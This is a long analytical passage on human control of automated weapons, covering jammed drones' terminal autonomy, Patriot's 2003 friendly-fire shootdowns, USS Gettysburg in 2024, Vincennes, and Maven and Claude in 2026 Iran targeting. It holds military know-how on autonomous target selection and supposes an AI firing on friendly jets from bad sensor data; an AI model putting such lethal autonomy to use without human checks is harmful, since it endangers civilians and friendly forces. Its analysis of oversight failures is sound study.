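Euromaidan Press interviewed more than a dozen developers, soldiers and analysts and concluded that no weapon could yet navigate, detect, select and strike fully autonomously. But one interviewee, a drone developer for Ukraine's National Guard, said that both sides already had this capability and did not use it widely. The evidence that such drones can be built is much stronger than the evidence that anyone uses them routinely.

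### Keeping a gate when the link is gone

One argument for letting drones finish an attack without a radio link is that jamming would otherwise stop them. A person can refuse an attack in its last seconds only if the drone's picture reaches them and their answer gets back, and the enemy has put a jammer beside the target to prevent this. If the drone must wait for a final yes, anyone with a jammer can cancel the attack, and the drone becomes useless against the equipment most worth protecting. ARI wants a legal minimum for human involvement, but it still ranks lost communications as the strongest operational case for autonomy.

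The argument applies to radio, but a drone can also trail a fibre-optic cable that carries the picture and the commands, which jammers can't block. Such drones made up 70% of those used by Ukraine's National Guard in September 2026, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). Their pilots can still call off an attack at the last second. But cables can break, and they limit how far a drone can fly.

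Where radio is the only option, the last dependable human gate has to come before the jamming begins. Software still doesn't have to choose the target, since the pilot can mark one while the link works. The case is harder when the link fails before the pilot has found a target. A drone in cruise mode then flies on until contact returns, but one that starts searching by itself has replaced the pilot's judgment as well as steering.

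People can also approve an attack before launch, which suits targets that don't move. An operator of the Lyutyi, a drone that Ukraine sends against Russian oil refineries, told CSIS that he receives a 15- to 20-page plan with satellite images, air defences and a minute-by-minute schedule. This works badly for trucks, because nobody can identify at launch which truck will be on the road when the drone arrives. Even a short-range FPV flight often takes more than 20 minutes, and a Hornet cruising at 100 km/h needs an hour and a half to fly 150 km. A commander can instead approve a type of target within an area and a period, as with LOCAAS. ZIR's software already accepts missions to find and attack targets inside a specified zone.

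As with Phalanx, the protection such limits give depends on who else comes within reach. Suppose a drone watches a road and attacks the first vehicle that its software labels military. Each hour 30 civilian vehicles pass, of which the software mislabels 2%, and six military ones, of which it recognises 70%. That makes 0.6 false matches an hour against 4.2 correct ones, so one attack in eight hits civilians. If vehicles pass at random, limiting the search to ten minutes cuts the chance of a wrong attack from about 12% per flight to 7%, but only because the drone more often attacks nothing, and one attack in eight is still wrong. Choosing a road with one civilian vehicle an hour lowers that share to about one in 200. The time limit matters mainly because a road with almost no civilians tonight may be busy in the morning.

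A geographic limit also requires the drone to know where it is, and jamming disrupts satellite navigation too. Ukraine's defence ministry says its AI-equipped drones compare the ground below with stored satellite images (Euromaidan Press, *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system*, 2026). An error in that comparison would shift the boundary of the permitted zone.

The remaining safeguard is to abort when the lock becomes doubtful, as happened with the van under the stricter threshold. If this stopped a fifth of the attacks that would have hit, the hit rate would fall from 75% to 60%, and crews would need 1.67 drones per hit instead of 1.33. At $480 a drone, each hit would cost about $160 more, and some targets would escape. The designers would still have to decide where the aborted drone should go, because it may be carrying four kilograms of explosives and nobody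 can steer it.

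## Patriot in 2003: human gates on an automatic system

Patriot is the US Army's main defence against aircraft and short-range ballistic missiles, and its crews can choose whether to keep a person in the loop. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, they destroyed nine Iraqi missiles. They also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen, and some form of human gate was in place each time.

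### How a battery engages

A Patriot battery has one radar, a control station in the back of a truck and up to eight launchers. According to the U.S. Army's *Patriot Air Defense System*, the radar searches the sky, detects and tracks objects and later guides the missile. A computer in the control station helps the crew sort the tracks into unknown, friendly and hostile, and can send a launch command by cable or radio. The older interceptor, PAC-2, explodes close to its target, while the newer PAC-3 has its own seeker and hits the target directly. Several batteries report to a battalion command post, where an officer called the tactical director supervises them.

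The software also classifies each track as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or some other type, largely from how it moves. Misclassifying a friendly aircraft as a missile can be fatal for its pilot because crews have special authority to fire quickly at missiles.

A 1987 U.S. Army manual lists separate settings for identification (automatic or manual) and engagement (automatic or semi-automatic), so a crew can let the software identify tracks and still control the firing. The operator is in the loop in semi-automatic mode, where each launch needs approval, and on the loop in automatic mode. The operator can abort a missile in flight in either mode.

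John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who has worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, is the best-known critic of its automatic mode. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recalls one of the manufacturer's engineers saying that the mode's logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. After a person gave the go-ahead, Safeguard's computer ran most of the battle. That suited a nuclear war, in which few friendly aircraft would be near the targets and commanders would accept great risks. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where airliners, friendly jets and enemy missiles may all be in the air at once.

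Hawley's main complaint is that automatic mode is nearly all-or-nothing. It has few "decision leverage points", places where an operator can influence how the software reaches its decision. For example, an operator might want the software to require stronger evidence near a friendly airbase. Without a control for that, the operator can only cancel individual shots or turn the mode off.

The Army first fielded Patriot in 1984 with guidance not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because engaging a ballistic missile was too fast and complex for a person to direct each step. Hawley says there were reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but the Army came home confident and reduced its crews' training and experience. He wrote a paper in 1992 warning about this reliance on automation.

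### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on its screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, heading straight for the battery. The crew sent an IFF query, received no reply and fired. The Tornado's pilot and navigator died instantly, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

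The software recognised anti-radiation missiles by their flight path and other features, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its programmers had set the criteria broadly enough to cover many such missiles from around the world, and a jet descending to land also met the criteria. The British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have matched the known threat from Iraq. Iraq fired no anti-radiation missiles during the war, as The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) points out.

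The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. The battery could query Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, but had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form that all coalition aircraft used. Those codes would have helped only if the fault had left Mode 1 working. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with another battery. McCarthy (2013) concludes in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* that the battery depended on a single source of identification, which failed.

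Scharre (2016) writes in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that the battery in this engagement was in a semi-automatic mode that required human approval for each shot, and that the operator accepted the computer's wrong classification. The crew checked IFF, but this added no independent evidence because the missing IFF reply had already helped to produce the missile label.

The British board found that the crew had about a minute to decide, and that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if they had waited for its flight path to change. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds, perhaps counting only the last part of the engagement. Either way, the crew had a deadline because the software had classified the Tornado as a missile. A real missile would soon have hit the radar, whereas waiting for a Tornado to land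 would have done no harm. The misclassification therefore also took away the time the crew needed to discover it. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that US investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed its rules.

### The F/A-18 and the standby order

Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16. The pilot took the radar for an enemy system and fired a missile at the battery, but nobody was hurt. By then pilots feared flying near Patriots, and Navy Lieutenant Nathan White listed them among his top concerns in his last email home (UPI, 2003).

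Commanders had improvised a gate in response to the loss of the Tornado. Hawley explains that they left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. They intended this to give people a second look at each target.

On 2 April White was flying one of two F/A-18s back from a bombing mission over Baghdad. According to the US research organisation CNA (2018), an E-3 radar surveillance aircraft was tracking both jets and reporting them as friendly. Patriot was also tracking them, but its software did not match its tracks with the E-3's and classified the jets as unknown.

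A Patriot battery then reported an incoming ballistic missile, and the battalion command post marked the track as one. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, also reported a missile and concluded it was heading for the battery and the troops it was defending. The agreement made everyone "increasingly confident", according to the official summary quoted in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004).

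The tactical director gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the director only wanted the batteries to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor destroyed White's aircraft and killed him.

Accounts of the order differ. The official summary says the command post ordered the launch of two missiles, while Hawley writes that it gave a ready order, which amounted to an order to engage. Both may be describing the same order, with the summary reporting its effect and Hawley its intention.

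They also differ on what was on the screen. CNA says the software misclassified the leading jet as a missile. Hawley says radar interference created a track where no object existed, and the interceptor's seeker looked for the nonexistent missile and found the F/A-18. *Machine Failing*, a 2024 study of how software development contributes to military accidents, describes a mechanism that could fit both accounts. When Patriot radars close to each other followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce false missile paths, or "ghost tracks".

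### Why the second look never happened

In automatic mode, the system can launch only if the software has classified a track as a threat, no operator has stopped the engagement, and a launcher is ready. On 2 April the first two conditions were already met, so only standby was preventing the shot that the software had selected. The order to get ready met the third condition.

In semi-automatic mode the same order would have been harmless, because an operator would still have had to approve the launch. The improvised gate used one control both to prepare the launcher and to permit the shot, so it could work only if the person using it remembered which mode the batteries were in. The director was in the battalion command post, away from the batteries, and Hawley says the director either did not know their mode or forgot it under pressure.

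Standby also did not make anyone examine the target. CNA found that the operator had not looked at the track data before giving the order and had not been monitoring the available reports that the aircraft was friendly. The two batteries' agreement was poor evidence because they used the same kind of radar and software, and their own signals may have caused the interference. The E-3's report was better evidence because it came from a different type of radar in a different place.

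A better gate would have let crews warm up the launchers without permitting a shot, then required approval to fire on one specific track, with the E-3's report shown alongside it. That approval would still have taken time, and the batteries were in automatic mode to avoid such delays.

The director could still have aborted the interceptor after launch. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not doing so, but Central Command decided against any discipline. Hawley calls the board's reasoning hindsight bias and argues that the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

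### Rare errors among 41,000 flights

A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, reviewed Patriot's performance. It counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles in 30 days, amid about 41,000 coalition flights. That is roughly 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. About 60 Patriot batteries were in the region, so they may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times.

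Suppose, as an invented example, that the software recognises every real missile but wrongly labels one friendly flight in 1,000 as a missile. Over the war's 41,000 friendly flights, it would raise 41 false alarms alongside nine correct ones, so only 18% of its missile alarms would be correct. For an error rate *e* per friendly flight, the share of correct alarms is 9 / (9 + 41,000 × *e*).

| Friendly flights mislabelled | False alarms | Real missiles | Share of alarms that are correct |
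|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 9 | 69% |
| 1 in 20,500 | 2 | 9 | 82% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 9 | 96% |

In a battle with 200 enemy missiles and 200 friendly flights, the software with the 1-in-1,000 error rate would produce 0.2 false alarms on average, and 99.9% of its alarms would be correct. An operator who trusted every alarm would do well in that battle but badly over Iraq with the same software. The task force similarly wrote that largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for the 2003 war.

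The 1-in-20,500 row matches the shots that crews actually fired at friendly aircraft, in two of 11 engagements, the 18% that Hawley calls unacceptable. (*Machine Failing* gives 25% because it also counts the F-16 incident, in which Patriot did not fire.) The software must have made more mistakes than that. Robert Riggs, a television reporter embedded with Patriot units, said that operators were seeing missiles that did not exist and friendly aircraft labelled as missiles. A person who knew the system's faults could evidently act as a gate. In Riggs's account, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, a technician from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, ran into a command post shouting "Don't shoot!"

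No real anti-radiation missiles appeared during the war, so every alarm for one was false, however good the software was. The crew that fired at the Tornado could not have known this on the third day of the air campaign, but planners had little reason to expect these missiles and could have set a stricter test for them.

Errors this rare would be hard to find by testing. If each flight gave the batteries 100 separate chances to make a mistake, there were 4.1 million chances during the war, and two fatal errors would be a rate of about one in two million. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was no higher, engineers would need about six million independent trials without an error.

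### Nine missiles stopped

The same automatic operation did the job the Army had sent Patriot to do. Batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Other sensors confirmed eight of the engagements as successes, and the task force judged the ninth a probable success. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that batteries did not fire at another six Iraqi missiles because of where they were expected to land.

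These missiles were fairly easy targets in that they were slow and, unlike Iraq's Scuds in 1991, did not break up in flight. But their short range left little time, and commanders wanted to hit them high up in case they carried chemical warheads. One that landed on a crowded camp could have killed many more people than the two mistakes did. Comparing nine intercepts with three deaths does not settle whether automatic mode was worth its risk, because nobody knows how many of the nine a slower system would have stopped.

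After White's death, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved each engagement. Hawley says this stricter gate was often too slow for ballistic missiles and in effect took Patriot out of the fight. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so the rule was never tested. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

### Shared sensing, separate release

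The task force wanted operators to have more control over firing, with new software, displays and training to support them. It also wanted Patriot to receive and combine data from other radars. It found that the communication links and track-matching software were so poor that a battery could be "very much alone". It called for repairs to Mode 4 IFF, which had already performed badly in exercises, and for safe corridors for aircraft returning to base.

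More human control and more integration are compatible because they apply to different steps. Identification improves when the software can draw on every radar, flight plan and IFF reply, which is a good reason to integrate the sensing closely. Firing can still wait for a person, who would then have better information to judge than a single symbol.

Software that combined Patriot's tracks with those from an E-3 could show when they conflicted and hold the shot until an operator resolved the conflict. For example, Patriot might display a two-second-old missile track where the E-3 had been following a friendly jet for 20 minutes. In the Tornado's case, other sensors or a flight plan could have shown a friendly aircraft whose transponder was not responding, and the British board thought that a wider view of the airspace would have made the Patriot crew more likely to recognise it.

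Combining data creates new errors. Two radars rarely place an object at the same point, so software has to decide whether two nearby tracks are one aircraft or two. If it merges an incoming missile with a friendly jet, it may hide the missile. *Machine Failing* describes a possible case aboard USS Vincennes in 1988. The ship's Aegis system may have changed the airliner's track number after combining data with another ship, then given the old number to a Navy jet that was landing. Crew members who asked about the old number would have heard that the aircraft was descending. Sharing data can also spread one mistake to everyone, as happened with the two Patriot batteries' reports and with bad sensor data aboard USS Gettysburg in 2024.

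CNA argues that focusing on the final decision can lead people to overlook earlier opportunities for human control. Planners chose to put Patriots in the Karbala Gap, where White was flying, and did not set up return corridors. A corridor would have protected him without requiring anyone to spot a false track in a few seconds, much as aircraft are protected by being kept away from a Phalanx gun. But it would also have left a path that an enemy might exploit.

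### Training people to doubt the machine

The Army's habits encouraged automation bias in Patriot crews. Hawley's 2007 report describes a Patriot culture of "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." Tests had already shown that the software misclassified tracks, but the warnings did not reach operator training. Crews practised drills until they could perform them quickly, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions. The Army's own inquiry said that Patriot was "too lethal" for crews trained to such a limited standard.

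Scharre argues that human control limits the scale of an error, because different people are unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time, while identical software may fail everywhere at once. Training every crew to trust the same display weakens this protection. Hawley calls an automated system with an inadequately trained crew "a de facto fully automated system".

Crews can't gain the missing judgment from experience, because most would never have seen a real missile engagement. There were nine among about 60 batteries, an average of 0.15 per battery in the war. An Army general described the job to Hawley as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by a minute of panic. Crews therefore need to practise on simulated cases in which the software is wrong, the IFF gets no reply or two sensors disagree, and to work out why. Hawley warns that simulators are limited too, because the extreme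 situations in which people most need to intervene are the hardest to reproduce.

*Machine Failing* argues that better operators would probably not have made much difference, because the IFF problems left them too little time and information to overrule the computer. It puts more blame on a development process that brought users in only when the design was nearly finished. The argument is strongest for the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, who had little to consult besides the computer. It is weaker for the F/A-18 shootdown, where the E-3's report was available and an operator who understood the launch modes could have avoided giving the order.

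After 2003, the Army added more oversight to the decision to fire, taught Patriot crews to question the computer's labels and developed a larger battalion command post to replace the van from which two people ran an engagement. But when it tested new software and the new post in 2006, crews again shot down simulated friendly aircraft, and Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar errors still occurred when tests departed from the script.

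## USS Gettysburg in 2024: a human decision on bad sensor data

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the US Navy cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two of the Navy's own F/A-18 fighters over the Red Sea and destroyed one of them. It did so despite having several kinds of sensor, data links to friendly aircraft and a captain who decided when to shoot, whereas Patriot's crews in 2003 had few ways to check what their own screens showed.

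### How Aegis divides the work

Aegis, the combat system on Gettysburg and most other large US warships, has three main parts. The SPY-1 radar searches in every direction and tracks what it finds. The command-and-decision software combines those tracks with IFF replies, data-link messages and radio signals that the ship's receivers pick up. It then helps the crew label each track friendly, unknown or hostile. The weapon control system schedules launches and guides missiles.

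The crew authorises fire at the step between command-and-decision and weapon control, unless it has chosen an automatic mode. According to Shukla (2026) in *Anatomy of a Fratricide*, three people took part in that decision on Gettysburg: the officer running air defence, the tactical action officer, who directs the ship's fighting for the captain, and the captain.

Aegis also has an automatic gate. In Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, explains that the system sends an encrypted IFF query, called Mode 5, before any missile launch and will not fire at an aircraft that gives a valid reply. This works like a software interlock, but it does not block the shot when there is no reply, whether because the target is a missile or because the ship's IFF is broken. The crew relies on the same replies to label the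 track, so one IFF fault can defeat both the automatic gate and the human one.

### Two shots in about a minute

Gettysburg directed air and missile defence for the strike group of the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman. On the evening of 21 December (UTC), the group made its first strikes on Houthi positions in Yemen. The Houthis answered with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected, and commanders sent some of the strike jets to help with the defence. Air Force Times reports that this change surprised Gettysburg's captain, who called his superiors to voice concern.

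By 23:23 most aircraft had landed. People on Gettysburg believed that all of them had, but a few fighters, tankers and an E-2D Hawkeye radar aircraft were still flying. Gettysburg detected two incoming tracks, which were F/A-18s preparing to land on Truman. The first had already checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. Gettysburg's crew mistook the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles, and within about two minutes they had fired an SM-2 missile at the first one in what they considered self-defence.

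The two aviators in that jet assumed the SM-2 was chasing a drone. When the missile turned towards them, they ejected just before it hit. Both survived with minor injuries.

About 40 seconds after the first launch, Gettysburg fired at the second jet, five nautical miles behind. Its pilot lit the afterburners and kept a hand on the ejection handle. The missile's motor burned out, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet, the crew recounted in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Gettysburg also targeted a third friendly jet but did not fire.

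As in the Tornado shootdown, the crew faced a deadline because the aircraft had been wrongly labelled. One clue to the error was the jet's speed, which Shukla puts at 300 knots, about half the speed Tollast gives for Houthi cruise missiles. But the group was also defending itself against much slower drones, so low speed alone did not show that a track was harmless.

### What the crew's sensors were missing

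The Navy's investigation, released in December 2025, and Eyer's essay both describe faults in almost every source that could have identified the jets. Eyer wrote ten months before the release and relied partly on unnamed informants, so the details that only he gives are less certain.

| Source | What it should provide | What went wrong | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's radar | A continuous track | The crew reduced its coverage while a helicopter landed, until shortly before the shots | TWZ |
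| Mode 5 IFF | A coded reply from friendly aircraft | Replies went stale, did not appear or did not match other tracks | TWZ |
| Link 16 data network | Each aircraft's own report of its identity and position | It was down from about 18:00 to just after 21:00, and had been unreliable for weeks | Air Force Times |
| Cooperative Engagement Capability | Radar data shared among ships and aircraft | It was not working that night | Station HYPO |
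| E-2D Hawkeye | A second radar view from the air | Its radar had problems | TWZ |
| Electronic-warfare receivers | The type of radar an aircraft is using | An operator recognised the jet, but the report stuck in the software | Station HYPO |

The reduced radar coverage mattered because the software attaches an aircraft's identification to its radar track. If the radar loses the aircraft and finds it again, the software may start a new track without the identification. Eyer says this happened: at least one operator had received a valid Mode 5 reply from the jet before the helicopter landing, and someone labelled the jet a hostile missile when the radar picked it up again.

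He also blames the command-and-decision software, in which Mode 5 replies, electronic-warfare reports and the position reports that aircraft send over Link 16 sometimes got stuck. He says the Navy delivered the program in a rush and did not tell the ship about its faults. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) says that no mechanical failures contributed. That can be true only in a narrow sense, because the investigators listed the condition of the ship's IFF and Link 16 among the circumstances of the captain's mistake.

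The ship's IFF system was faulty, and the crew would have been safer if they had known it. During the previous week, the ship's log recorded an average of eleven Mode 5 failures a day. Five more occurred in the last five hours, about twice that rate, and nobody reported them up the chain of command. The watch in the combat information center was changing over at about the time of the shots, and the people on duty did not know about the fault. The investigators wrote of an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working.

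An example with invented numbers shows how much this belief matters. Suppose a ship detects 1,000 unknown tracks, of which 100 are missiles and 900 are friendly aircraft, and missiles never reply to IFF. If working equipment misses 1% of friendly replies, nine friendly aircraft appear silent, and 100 of the 109 silent tracks, or 92%, are missiles. If a fault makes the equipment miss 30% of friendly replies, 270 friendly aircraft appear silent, and only 27% of the silent tracks are missiles. Silent tracks look the same on the screen in both cases, so an operator who doesn't know about the fault will put the chance that one is a missile at 92% instead of 27%.

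Designers could reveal such a fault by having the system regularly query a friendly aircraft whose position it already knows, such as the ship's own helicopter. If no reply came back, the display could warn that a missing reply from any other aircraft was weak evidence that it was hostile. Blocking all missile launches whenever this test failed would be much riskier, because with a failure every hour or two, the ship might be unable to fire when a real missile arrived.

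### Who could have stopped it

The investigators concluded that bad equipment did not fully explain the shootdown. They called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" and found that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. The strike group lacked "forceful backup", the Navy's term for a subordinate or colleague speaking up, and persisting, when something looks wrong.

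Eyer describes two failures of this sort. The operator who recognised the jet's radar reported it by pressing a button but did not also call out to the captain. Someone on the carrier announced over the air-defence radio circuit that the jet was friendly, but did not repeat it or say it forcefully enough for anyone to act.

The admiral commanding the strike group could also veto a shot. Under the Navy's "command by negation", a subordinate acts unless a superior objects, which puts the superior on the loop. At 23:25 the group's legal officer noticed friendly symbols on a track the force had labelled a cruise missile, and then a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, who was monitoring the fight for the admiral, did not order the force to cease fire for almost five minutes. The investigators concluded that the admiral should have stopped the second shot, but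 he had only about 40 seconds after the first launch to do so.

Gettysburg and the air wing had hardly practised together. The ship had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days, and a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a group exercise from ten days to two. Nobody from Gettysburg's air-defence team seems to have attended the briefing for the strike. Shukla writes that the crew had a couple of printed slides from it, which left out the plan for the defending fighters and the zones in which ships and fighters could both engage.

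Shukla, an Indian Air Force officer, argues that dividing authority between two ships left each group of officers working in isolation, a lesson that supporters of separated designs may find awkward. Officers on Truman controlled the fighters, while officers on Gettysburg controlled the missiles. The carrier's approach controllers knew who was in the first jet because its crew had just checked in with them, but the people deciding whether to shoot it down were on Gettysburg.

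Adding more approvers would have helped only if they had other information. Four people who each independently miss an error half the time will all miss it in one case out of 16, but if they all rely on the same missing IFF reply, they may all miss it half the time. Gettysburg is strong evidence against the claim that separate components and a human decision are enough, because the ship had both, along with an automatic IFF check and an admiral who could overrule the captain. The approach controllers had information that did not depend on the faulty IFF, but it did not reach the captain in time.

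After the shootdown, the Navy found that the IFF fault affected ships across the fleet. TWZ reports that the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies and started 15 training initiatives. Both the corrections and the training were necessary, because new software alone would not make an operator repeat a warning that everyone ignored.

### Vincennes: good data that the crew misread

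On 3 July 1988 USS Vincennes, also an Aegis cruiser, was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that the Iranian military also used. The crew mistook the Airbus for an F-14 fighter. Seven minutes after take-off, the ship fired two missiles, which killed all 290 people on the plane.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's inquiry, could compare the crew's memories with the data Aegis had recorded. Several crew members remembered hearing that the aircraft was descending and speeding up as it approached. The recordings showed it climbing steadily at about 380 knots. An operator had also reported a military IFF code associated with F-14s, but the recordings contained no such reply from the airliner. The operator had probably left the range setting for a manual IFF query on the airfield and picked up a reply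 from a military aircraft there.

Fogarty blamed stress and expectation. The crew had received intelligence about F-14s at Bandar Abbas and were fighting a gun battle, so they interpreted new information as part of the attack they expected. One officer warned that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, but the captain raised a hand in acknowledgement and carried on.

The inquiry judged that Aegis itself had worked, but its correct data did not reach the captain. The large displays in front of the captain did not show altitude, so someone had to read it from a smaller screen and call it out. If Aegis had also reassigned the airliner's track number, as *Machine Failing* suggests, some of the crew read an altitude that was accurate but belonged to another aircraft.

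On Vincennes, the sensors correctly showed the airliner climbing, and the error arose between the computer and the captain. Gettysburg's crew had poor data on their screens, but some of them also had good information that they did not pass on effectively. Both crews expected an attack. On Gettysburg, the belief that every friendly aircraft had landed made any unidentified track look like a missile.

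### What a single AI would have known

A supporter of unified designs could argue that both accidents were human failures that one AI running the whole sequence would have avoided. This argument is fairly strong for Vincennes. Software applying the simplified IF-THEN rule for an Aegis warship to the recorded track would not have labelled Flight 655 hostile, because the airliner was climbing and flying at less than 400 knots. Faulty memory of the altitude and the distraction of the gun battle would not have affected the software either.

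However, the benefit would have come from connecting the radar more closely to identification. As with Patriot, the captain could still have decided whether to fire, with a display showing "climbing, 380 knots, may be an airliner".

A single AI on Gettysburg would have had the same gap in radar coverage while the helicopter landed, the same incomplete IFF replies and the same Link 16 network. According to Eyer, the ship's orders were to destroy anything it could not positively identify as friendly. An AI following those orders with this data would probably have fired at both jets.

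It might also have fired at the third, which the human crew spared. Software would not have needed to wait 40 seconds between shots, which would have left even less time for a warning. Unless its designers had connected it to the voice radio, it would not have received "Stop shooting at us."

An AI could have had some advantages. If the messages really were getting stuck in the command-and-decision software, a new system replacing it might not have had that fault, though it would have had others. The AI could have kept a record of IFF failures through the change of watch and given less weight to a missing reply after each failure. With access to the carrier's flight log, it could have subtracted landings from launches and calculated that friendly aircraft were still in the air, which would have corrected the crew's most dangerous belief.

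But engineers would have to think of each of these checks in advance and supply the data for it. None requires the AI to control the missiles. The same software could have alerted the captain that IFF had failed five times in five hours and that several friendly aircraft had not yet landed. The case for also giving it the launch decision depends on speed, which is a serious argument when a supersonic missile is approaching, but on 22 December a faster decision would only have made the mistake happen sooner.

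### Friendly fire in 2026

US forces again lost aircraft to friendly fire during the 2026 war with Iran, and investigators have not yet published a full account of either incident. On 2 March three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed Kuwaiti air defences without naming a weapon. Later press reports suggested that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had fired three missiles while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace. Officials had not confirmed this, according to Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*.

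On 4 December a US F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz and was soon safe. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) quotes CENTCOM's preliminary finding of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". CENTCOM did not name the other aircraft's type, and it is unclear whether a weapon hit the F-16 directly. Neither incident is yet evidence for or against either design, because nobody has publicly established what the shooters' sensors showed or how much of the targeting was automatic.

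## Maven in the Iran war: targeting software with human approval

Planners of a bombing campaign usually have hours or days to decide, while a missile crew may have only seconds, so a human gate should be easier to keep in planning. When the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, US planners used the Maven Smart System, software that finds possible targets and matches weapons to them but leaves the order to a person. Maven is therefore separated by authority. The protection this gives depends on how long the approver has for each target and whether they can see anything the software did not select.

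### From sensor feed to strike order

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, when its analysts had far more drone video than they could watch. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the current software, built mainly by the data company Palantir. The software puts drone video, satellite images, radar data, intercepted signals and documents on one map. CENTCOM's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Image-recognition models draw a yellow box around each possible target, and an analyst can confirm or correct the label. When a user picks a target, the software ranks the available aircraft and other weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result.

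Planners used to need eight or nine separate systems for this, according to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, and people moved each detection from one to the next. Each handover gave another person a chance to notice something odd, although nobody designed the handovers as safety checks. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war.

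The Pentagon wants to connect every service's sensors to every service's weapons, a plan called Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control. Its budget request for 2027 includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related platform, the Joint Fires Network. Linking 179 data sources directly to, say, 50 kinds of weapon would take 8,950 connections, while linking them all to one shared hub would take 229. A hub lets a ship fire at a launcher that only an Army drone has seen, but it also makes a wrong entry available to all 50 kinds of weapon.

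Maven's language models, unlike its image models, summarise documents, answer analysts' questions in plain English and look for patterns across thousands of detections. Anthropic's Claude has done this work so far, and was the first language model from a leading AI company on the Pentagon's classified networks. An unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produces Maven's image models, said that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Nobody has published the measurements behind those figures.

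The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, however, credits Claude with suggesting about 1,000 targets on the war's first day. That figure is probably for Maven as a whole, because CSIS reports that Maven helped to strike almost the same number of targets in the first 24 hours. Defense One (2026) also describes Claude as one component of Maven.

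In early 2026, Anthropic refused to allow the Pentagon "any lawful use" of Claude or to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026), reports that a federal appeals court upheld that label in September, a month after a court in California found a parallel label unconstitutional.

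US and Israeli forces had struck 13,000 targets by the end of the first month of the war, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Maven supported almost all of the US strikes, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026).

### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. They killed at least 157 people, most of them children, according to Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties. Several news organisations have cited US officials who confirmed that US forces were involved. By late November the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation, O'Connor reported.

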